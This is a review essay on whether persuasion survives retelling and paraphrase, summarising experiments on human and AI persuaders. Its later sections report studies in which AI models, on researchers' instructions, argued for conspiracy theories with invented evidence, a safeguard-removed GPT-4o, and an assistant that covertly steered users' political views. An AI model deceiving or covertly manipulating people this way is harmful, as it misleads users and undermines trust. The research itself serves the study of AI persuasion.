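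Retelling also adds opinions and changes a story's tone. *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, by Grigorian and Ngoh, describes ten experiments by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim (2021) with more than 11,000 participants. As people retold news stories, opinions replaced facts and the tone became more negative, even when the original contained nothing negative. The researchers found that this was strongest when retellers thought they knew more than their audience. These retellers wanted to give guidance, and a negative point seemed a good way to get attention. When the good news in a story was more surprising than the bad, retellers made the story more positive. Letting people look back at the original reduced these changes but didn't stop them.

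A message whose tone has shifted can still persuade people, but of something different. Melumad and colleagues suggest that a report on vaccines might reach one group as a dire warning about disease and another as a scornful dismissal of the threat. Both versions could influence their readers, but at least one would no longer have the intended effect.

Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) measured a message's content separately from its influence on people. They gave the first person in each ten-person chain information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical. As people passed the information on, it became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended up with very different messages. People's judgements of the chemical's risk were preserved better than the facts. But this was partly because people adjusted the message to fit their existing views, and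 so passed on their own opinions along with the original information.

### Does retold news still persuade?

Some kinds of message may survive retelling better than others. *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2020) compared episodic frames, which present an issue through one person's story, with thematic frames, which use statistics and general trends. In a series of online surveys, participants from nationally representative samples in Denmark retold a news article along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The article was about cutting welfare benefits and contained one frame of each kind.

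The *Online Appendix for Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks* gives the wording of both versions. The one opposing the cut described Rikke Hansen, a 35-year-old single mother with a back injury who struggled to buy food at the end of the month. Readers also learned that 26% of recipients were poor and that a 10% cut would push many more into poverty. The version supporting the cut described Jesper Jørgensen, a 31-year-old who played computer games all day. Each version was about 100 words long in Danish, and people in a pretest found them equally easy to read. Aarøe and Petersen argue that a story about one person fits the way people naturally think, so people retell it more faithfully and find it more persuasive when they hear it from someone else. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that stories have only a small advantage when people read them directly, and retelling could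 widen that advantage.

Aarøe and Petersen also found that frames became less persuasive when retellers distorted them, which is evidence that the gist of a message isn't always enough. Retellers can probably omit Rikke Hansen's age without weakening her story, but "a woman on benefits doesn't have much money" leaves out the children, the injury and most of the reasons for sympathy.

*Through the Grapevine* (Carlson, 2019) found a larger loss after a single retelling. In the first experiment, people read a Reuters article about the American economy in early 2017 and wrote a message telling someone else about it. In the second, members of a nationally representative sample read either the article or one of these messages. The messages were much shorter and less precise than the article, and people who read them did worse on a quiz about the facts. According to Carlson's *Learning about politics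 from others gives you less information*, people who read the article came to think the economy was doing worse, while people who read the messages didn't change their view.

Taken literally, that is a retention of zero. However, Republicans had written about the economy more positively and Democrats more negatively, so individual messages could have persuaded readers in opposite directions and left the average unchanged. The one exception to the poor quiz results was people who read a message from someone who knew more than they did and supported the same party. They learned as many facts as people who read the article, although Carlson found that they still formed different opinions.

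Conversation may also influence people more than a short written message does. In a 2018 experiment, James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain showed some people partisan television and then had them talk with people who hadn't watched it. The programmes changed the non-watchers' views too, and how much depended on which parties the people in the group supported. In conversation, people can ask questions, repeat the points that work and respond to doubts, which they can't do in a note to a stranger.

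Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, give the most detailed figures for a single retelling. They recorded spoken forecasts of a rise or fall in house prices in an unnamed American city and in the revenue of an unnamed retailer. Some versions sounded reliable, with phrases such as "I am highly confident", and others unreliable. After listening, 540 people recorded their own versions, with a chance to win $20 if their recording moved listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling and gave their own forecasts.

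Nearly all the retellings included the prediction, but only 30–45% included anything about how reliable it was. Length didn't explain the omission. Even among retellings of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, the people and the AI model coding the transcripts all agreed that reliability came up in only about 20%.

The effect on listeners followed the same pattern. After retelling, the gap in beliefs between people who heard a rise predicted and those who heard a fall was 30% smaller, which suggests that a retold forecast keeps about 70% of its effect. The experiment compared only opposite forecasts and had no control group that heard nothing. Retelling reduced the effect of a forecast's reliability much more, by about 90%. In the original recordings, reliable forecasts moved people about twice as much as unreliable ones. One retelling removed around half the effect of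 the reliable forecasts and almost none of the effect of the unreliable ones, so both then moved people by about the same amount.

The people who retold the forecast still remembered well how reliable it was when Graeber and colleagues asked them afterwards, and they thought that passing on its reliability was about as important as passing on the prediction itself. The reliability didn't come to mind while they were speaking. When a note on the screen reminded people to mention both, the gap between how well they passed on the two disappeared.

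This resembles the sleeper effect, but it happens between people and takes minutes instead of weeks. In both cases, a claim loses the information that would tell people how far to trust it. This can also happen inside an organisation. Graeber and colleagues cite a later review of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on weapons in Iraq, which found that officials left out qualifiers from the full report when they wrote its executive summary.

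In another version of the experiment, the speakers gave figures, for example that revenue would fall by about 8% and that they were 90% confident. Only about 45% of retellers repeated the forecast figure, but retelling reduced the forecast's effect on listeners' beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by only about 13%, although this estimate is very uncertain. Telling listeners that revenue will fall "a lot" can convey much of what the 8% figure would, whereas telling a mechanic to tighten bolts "a lot" is a poor substitute for specifying 25 newton metres.

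### When AI systems do the retelling

AI systems now summarise messages for other AI systems before anyone reads them. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) simulated long chains of this kind with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy of the model received a text and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, a final copy rewrote the result for a human reader. Each starting text went through 100 separate chains.

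One text was an invented news story about a city spending $4.7 million on its libraries. About nine of its 26 facts and other details survived, and it shrank from 195 words to about 50. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the model passed on the remaining core almost unchanged. If every step had removed 5% of what was left, almost nothing would have remained after 100 steps. So we can't predict the result of a long chain by compounding the loss from one step, as we could if copying errors were independent.

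Retelling preserved mostly the basic outline of the story. The city's name survived in every chain, and the amounts of money usually did too. Quotations and expressions of doubt mostly vanished within three steps. Only 1% of those who read the final version could identify the councillor who had voted against the plan. In a separate test with a text that set out three views on data privacy, on average fewer than one of the three survived.

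Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. After 100 steps of AI retelling, all ten had moved to nearly the same middling level of confidence. This looks like the loss of reliability information in human retelling, but the AI chains also changed how confident the texts sounded.

Strongly emotional posts about changing jobs became much calmer, whereas news tends to become more negative when people retell it. Posts that began as angry or anxious usually stayed recognisably so through all 100 steps, but disgust almost always turned into hope or anxiety. The biggest change often came at the end, when the model rewrote the posts for a human reader. Among the anxious posts, 96% were still mainly anxious after 100 steps, but only 27% were after this final rewrite, and most of the others had become hopeful.

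Some arguments also survived the chains better than others. When four arguments about a policy were passed along together, the two that people usually find stronger kept about 25% of their key ideas, compared with 14% for the weaker two. The difference mostly disappeared when each argument was passed along alone. If summaries tend to keep the best arguments, they may retain more of a message's persuasive effect than their length suggests. The earlier additive model, which gives each part the same chance of being lost, would then underestimate how well persuasion survives.

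To see how the changes affected readers, Ghafouri and Ferrara showed either the original or a version that had been through the chain to about 200 people for each type of text.

| What readers answered | Original | After the AI chain |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled correctly (library story) | 81% | 42% |
| Text presents both sides fairly (controversial speaker, 1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Confidence in own opinion (controversial speaker, 1–7) | 5.31 | 4.61 |
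| Support for hosting the speaker (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Text is convincing (hesitant sweetener passage, 1–7) | 3.28 | 4.32 |
| Would use sweeteners (hesitant sweetener passage, 1–7) | 2.93 | 2.53 |

Readers of the relayed library story remembered about half as many facts as readers of the original, but their support for the project didn't differ significantly. Support for hosting the speaker also stayed about the same. But no control group gave an opinion without reading anything, so we don't know whether the originals had persuaded anyone, or whether any persuasive effect survived the retelling. The originals may have had little effect, since the library story was a neutral news report and the text about the speaker gave arguments on both sides.

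In the sweetener results, readers found the relayed version of the hesitant passage more convincing, more credible and more worth sharing than the original, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. The measured effect of retelling can therefore depend on whether researchers ask how credible a text is or how willing readers are to act on it.

Emotional appeals seem to lose more when retold. Readers found a relayed version of an intense personal post less genuine than the original, and they wanted to support its author less (3.59 versus 4.15 on a seven-point scale). An appeal for help that depends on sounding like a real person in distress may need to keep more of its original wording than an argument about bus times does.

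## What carries the effect when an AI persuades people?

An AI persuader follows written instructions, so researchers can change one instruction at a time and measure how much of the effect remains. Since 2025 they have removed facts, length, speed, warmth, personal details and the back-and-forth of conversation in this way. If a message still persuades without one of these, losing it in rewriting or retelling probably does little to weaken the message.

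### Eight strategies and 707 issues

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Before each conversation, they randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. These included supplying plenty of facts and evidence, telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and drawing out the person's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. For the simplest strategy, they just told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

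Using facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight strategies, the average number of fact-checkable claims had a correlation of 0.76 with persuasion. With so few strategies, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true link could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. Comparing all the conditions, which differ in model and training as well as strategy, gives better evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across those conditions.

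Giving the model information about the person beforehand added little. The researchers tried giving it the participant's starting opinion and reasons, training it on personalised conversations, and using details such as age and party to choose its replies. These methods raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles persuaded significantly better than untailored ones. Even without personal data, the AI in the 2025 experiments could respond to whatever the person typed, so the 0.43 points measure the value of the extra information, not of tailoring as a whole. The small gain still suggests that an argument written for one voter would persuade another almost as well, unless it answers an objection that only the first voter has.

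Choosing between drafts mattered more. At each turn, the researchers had a model write at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points to the effect. For the smallest of them, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The chosen replies contained only about one extra claim per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would explain less than half a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as more relevant claims, a better order or better phrasing, but the experiment didn't test these separately. With commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were more alike.

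Two drafts written by the same model for the same purpose can differ noticeably in how well they persuade, which is a reason not to treat persuasion as a simple count of claims. But the drafts differ in content as well as wording, so the result doesn't show that a faithful paraphrase of the best draft would be less persuasive.

The most persuasive conditions also tended to be the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it used the facts strategy, compared with 78% when it used the others. The errors themselves don't seem to have helped persuasion, since telling one model to use made-up information increased its errors slightly but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The errors may occur because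 a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers who had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Everyone communicated by text, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

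| Persuader | Effect compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

No individual human did better than the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

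The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Judging by participants' ratings, the limits seem to have weakened the AI's arguments more than its warmth. Ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human than before. We would expect the opposite pattern if the AI had persuaded people mainly through warmth.

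Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, and accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly to persuasion. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

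These results suggest that a claim can still persuade when it contains a wrong figure, but not that a randomly garbled claim persuades as well as an intact one. An AI's mistakes are usually fluent and plausible, because it makes them while arguing for a position. Random damage might turn a claim into nonsense or into an argument for the other side.

The 89% refers to claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 claims to 20 brings the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim therefore adds less than the one before, and losing some of a long list should reduce the effect by less than the simple additive model predicts. The limited AI's results fit this, since it lost about two-thirds of its claims but only 30% of its effect. If we attribute the whole drop to the missing claims, each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by a little under a fifth, whereas the additive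 model predicts a reduction of half.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies they ended up making fewer than five. They still tied with an AI that made about 12. Either the debaters' claims were better chosen or the debaters were doing something else that the AI wasn't.

Claims may also matter less when the aim is to make people act, and the kind of fact may matter as much as the number of facts. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because in earlier work conversations full of general information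 had been less effective at getting people to act politically.

### Taking out the facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts, one at a time, from AI conversations about conspiracy theories. American participants described a theory they believed and explained why. An AI summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that tried to talk them out of the belief, and rated the same sentence again.

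In the first experiment, 1,290 people each had one of eight versions of this conversation. The researchers used two versions only to check whether how they measured belief affected the result, and they found no detectable difference. Of the other six, one was the standard conversation and five changed what the AI did or how the researchers introduced it.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
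|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without evidence, the AI still said the theory was false, but turned to analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message encouraged empathy, often for the victims of the events in question. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

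The effect fell from 10.9 to 3.8 points, or 35% of its original size, but this experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, still lowered their belief by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves 2.4 out of 9.5 points, or about 25%. Both percentages are very uncertain, but most of the effect clearly depended on something the instruction removed.

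The experiment removed facts, cited sources, precise details and logical argument all at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Costello and colleagues looked for clues in the AI's individual claims. Belief fell further when more of the claims were reasoning, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for decades. It fell less when more of them were moral or political judgements. These patterns are only hints, because the conversations could have differed in many other ways.

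When the AI was told to inform, it did much less rapport-building than in the standard conversation but about as much factual rebuttal, and belief fell by about the same amount. A paraphrase could therefore probably leave out the friendly phrases around an argument without losing much of its effect. Participants who changed their minds also mostly credited facts and logic.

The AI's status as a machine wasn't essential either. The treatment worked better on people who trusted AI more, but it still lowered belief by almost 11 points among those with fairly low trust. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds by a similar amount.

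The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message answering the person's stated reasons. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval: 58% to 101%). In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a single 200-word message had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with one model and 66% with another. Conversation probably helps, but someone who forwards only a good opening message could pass on most of the effect.

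These experiments are better at ruling out large losses than small ones. In the first, each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. The comparison between a single message and a conversation could reliably detect a loss of about 35%. A rewording that reduced the effect by a tenth or a fifth would probably have gone unnoticed in either experiment.

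### Why limits hurt in one study and brevity didn't in the other

Limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed reduced its effect on political opinions by 30%. Telling it to keep its replies short did not detectably reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The first restriction was much tighter, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

In the shortened conversations about conspiracy theories, the AI still wrote 588 words, or nearly 200 per message. The AI with human limits wrote about 55 words per message, or roughly 350 over a typical conversation, down from about 1,900. Shortening the conversations cut the number of claims by 32%, while the human limits cut it by 68%.

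Both models also cut a larger share of the words than of the claims. The shortened version kept 48% of the words but 68% of the claims, and the limited AI kept about 18% of the words but 32% of the claims. This is one reason a shorter message can keep more of its effect than its length suggests.

If each halving of the number of claims reduces the effect by a little under a fifth, the shortened conversations should have lost about 10% of their effect, or one point. Costello and colleagues had little chance of detecting such a small loss. Their estimate favoured the shorter version by 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, so a loss of one point is still possible. The same rule predicts that a single message, with 19 claims instead of 44, would lose about 22% of the conversation's effect, close to the estimated loss of 21%.

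The evidence doesn't justify reading much into how closely the results agree, because the two teams counted claims with different AI tools and measured different kinds of belief. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people whose conversations contained more specific factual claims did not change their minds more. This counts against the idea that each claim adds a little to the persuasive effect, although the AI may have written more to the people who resisted most, which would hide a real effect.

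The kind of belief could explain part of the difference. People who believe a conspiracy theory often have a few specific reasons, and the AI in these conversations replied directly to those reasons. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave may need one good explanation of the rod along its top edge, and further claims might add nothing. A person's view on immigration or housing may depend on many considerations, so a longer list of claims is more likely to include one that matters to them.

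Speed may matter too, because a slow partner gives people more time to think of objections than one that sends long replies quickly. The AI with human limits took about 92 seconds over each reply, while the AI told to be brief had no such delay. Hackenburg and colleagues changed both length and speed, so their experiment can't show how much of the 4.2-point loss came from each. Testing short, instant replies would help separate the two effects.

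### Words of certainty

Some research suggests that the effect comes from style rather than facts. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz with two possible answers per question. A human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of the answers, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the persuader's answer. People chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time.

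Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. It also used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which linguists call maximizers. Liu and colleagues tested whether features like these could explain Claude's advantage. Length seemed to explain much of it when they tested length alone, but that result was borderline and was no longer significant once they included the other features. Only maximizers still explained a significant part of the gap, about 1.4 of the 7.6 percentage points.

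If this held generally, persuasion would be more sensitive to paraphrase. An editor who changed "this is definitely the answer" to "this is probably the answer" would keep most of the content but remove the certainty. Retelling often has a similar effect, as it did when Ghafouri and Ferrara passed confident passages about sweeteners through AI chains.

But the rule doesn't seem to hold generally. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders but was still more persuasive. It also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", but adjusting for these words did not reduce its advantage. Even in the quiz research, another model, DeepSeek v3, used maximizers more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall.

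Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Someone who doesn't know a piece of trivia has little to go on except how sure their partner sounds, while people in a policy debate can weigh the arguments. The effect of sounding certain may also fade. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. When people stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they became less likely to follow its advice afterwards. The human persuaders' effectiveness didn't change over the quiz. None of these experiments randomly varied the use of words expressing certainty, so the evidence for their effect is only correlational.

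### How long the effect lasts

How long persuasion lasts may also depend on the kind of belief. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of the AI's effect remained after one month, and in the 2026 experiments, 14% remained after five to ten months. But Costello and colleagues report that the effect in their original 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs persisted without substantial change for two months. Someone who has heard one side of a policy debate will keep hearing the other side, while a person who has learned why the flag seems to wave may have no reason to return to the old belief.

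The AI's speed doesn't seem to explain the decay. Its effect lasted at least as well, proportionally, as that of the slower human persuaders, even though people might be expected to drop an argument sooner when they have little time to examine it. But when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

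Repeating the persuasion might make the effect last, but one field experiment suggests that this is hard to do subtly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an AI assistant that subtly promoted a position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while people used it for ordinary purposes, and found little effect. When the researchers instead gave people a single conversation that openly argued against their view, it moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to about five points on an IQ scale.

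One possible reason is that people using the assistant rarely got into a persuasive conversation. The survey experiments pay people to discuss one topic with full attention for about ten minutes, which helps every version of the AI they test. Outside a survey, attention may be the hardest ingredient of persuasion to do without.

### The paraphrase test that is missing

None of these studies directly tests paraphrase, which would keep every claim and change only the words. Whenever the researchers asked for a shorter, plainer or less factual version, the model wrote a new text, and the content changed too. The results suggest that facts and reasoning account for much of the effect and that a lot of the surrounding language is unnecessary.

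A direct test could start from Costello and colleagues' single messages. Each participant would state a belief and give reasons, and an AI would write one message in reply. A second AI would be told to reword that message while keeping every claim, the order of the claims and how confident each one sounds. Checkers who didn't know the purpose of the study would compare the two versions and reject any pair whose content differed. Each participant would be randomly assigned to read the original, the paraphrase or, as a control, a message about something unrelated.

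To measure the other kinds of damage on the same scale, another group could read the original with a third of its claims deleted at random, and another could read it with random misprints. In a live conversation, the second AI could reword each reply before the participant saw it. A comparison group would receive the original replies after the same delay, so that the delay couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

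The messages should include some that another model chose as the most persuasive of many drafts. If exact wording matters, it should matter most in these, because the selection may have favoured drafts that happened to contain an effective phrase, which a paraphrase would remove.

The test would have to be large. With about 350 people per group, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points. A single message had an effect of about 10 points over the control, so a paraphrase that kept 90% of that effect would differ from the original by only one point. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 21 times as many people, or roughly 7,400 per group. Three groups would need about 22,000 participants, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for the largest of their 2025 experiments.

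## Do persuasive claims have to be true?

A copy of a bridge plan has to match the engineer's original, and the original has to match the world. If the original gives a wrong load figure, a perfect copy is just as dangerous. A persuasive message may not need this kind of precision, because it only has to change what people think. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked to persuasion. But those conversations were about policies, where neither side is simply true or false. A harder test is to have the same persuader argue for true and false conclusions and see whether the false ones persuade less.

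### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that their confidence could rise or fall. They randomly assigned an AI to argue that the theory was true or false, and participants then rated their confidence again. In three of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. An AI fact-checker judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

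| AI persuader | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

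In the first two experiments, GPT-4o talked people into the theories about as effectively as it talked them out. The standard model argued for the theories as readily as the one without safeguards. The researchers didn't include a control group, because earlier experiments, including those by Costello and colleagues in *Just the Facts*, had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated conversation.

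The averages don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to abandon one almost completely.

People didn't seem to notice they were getting worse information. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and no more biased. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and left out conversations where the AI had disobeyed, the AI that argued against the theories got better ratings.

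After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied. A second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a correcting conversation, and they kept their new doubts afterwards.

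So a thorough check removed the effect of the false case and left the effect of the true one. But the check was unusually good, because it came within minutes and the second AI could read both the whole conversation and the first AI's instructions to mislead. Outside the laboratory, corrections often work less well. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of research showing that false claims can continue to influence people's reasoning after a retraction.

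The true case also had more effect on what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

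### When the AI has to stay accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, but the effect of its arguments for them fell by roughly two-thirds.

The AI's effect dropped for two reasons. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, the AI failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. On these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the overall drop, and the AI's failure to support the theory accounts for the rest. Costello and colleagues put more weight on that failure.

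The 64% is a rough estimate of how much persuasive effect remains when the case for a false conclusion loses most of its false claims. It suggests that lies helped, but that most of the effect didn't depend on them. Even in the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points. A persuader can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, which researchers call paltering, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately could miss it. For instance, governments have paid for cloud seeding, and mentioning this can make secret spraying sound more plausible.

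### How much does it help to be right?

Few people can work out whether a conspiracy theory is true during a ten-minute chat, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with definite answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* One was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it goes down). Participants answered 30 such questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5), that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

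Across the four experiments, when the AI disagreed with someone, it won them over 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 71% if it was arguing for a falsehood. This comparison uses only conversations in which the adviser's past record couldn't have caused the gap. The size of the advantage depended heavily on how sure people had been. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates:

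| Participant's first answer | AI's success if the participant was 50% confident | AI's success if the participant was 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |
| Right, so the AI argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |

The truth's advantage is therefore about one point among people who are unsure and 17 points among people who are nearly certain. Almost all of the difference comes from people who were confident and right, because people who were confident and wrong were nearly as easy to correct as people who were unsure.

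Feeling confident isn't enough, though. The questions were tricky, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

The truth's advantage also depended on hearing the argument. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. Among those who never learned the correct answers, true hints that contradicted their first answer persuaded 25% of the time and false ones 32%, so the truth had no advantage. In conversation, some false answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations.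 A falsehood like this fails because anyone can check it by doubling a number, which isn't possible for most claims about politics or history.

Truth itself may not produce the advantage. The AI may argue better for the answers it would have given anyway, which are normally correct. Human advisers provide some evidence against this explanation. They won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, and they defended the truth equally well whether or not they had got the question right themselves. The AI in the same experiment succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a borderline difference. The truth's advantage may be smaller when persuaders are more skilful, but the experiment was too small to establish that the advantage differed between humans and AI.

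In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, whether honest or deceptive arguments had the larger effect depends on how we measure it. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. They got 82% when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Deception moved the score further, by 15 points against 12, but it also had more answers to change, because people working alone got most questions right. Honest arguments removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone, while deceptive arguments removed about 22% of their correct answers.

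### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

Someone who can't judge a claim might still judge the person making it. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the adviser always right, right half the time or always wrong over the first four conversations. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among people who had received feedback, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people were unsure about the fifth question, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 61% of those who had received feedback and 89% of those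 who had not.

People seem to trust an AI until they have proof that they shouldn't. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of its first disagreements, before it had a track record, while human advisers won 50%.

The people without feedback were still harder to persuade of false answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the AI, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% if it was false. But the false answers didn't make them more skeptical of the AI later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even people who did get feedback couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them.

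Liu and colleagues found that trust fell from 73% to 61% after people confidently resisted a wrong answer from Claude. People who resist once may be harder to persuade in general, but trust did not fall in the same comparison for human persuaders. Jones's participants, unlike the quiz takers, earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have been less attentive to who was misleading them.

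### A modest advantage, or a matter of who is speaking?

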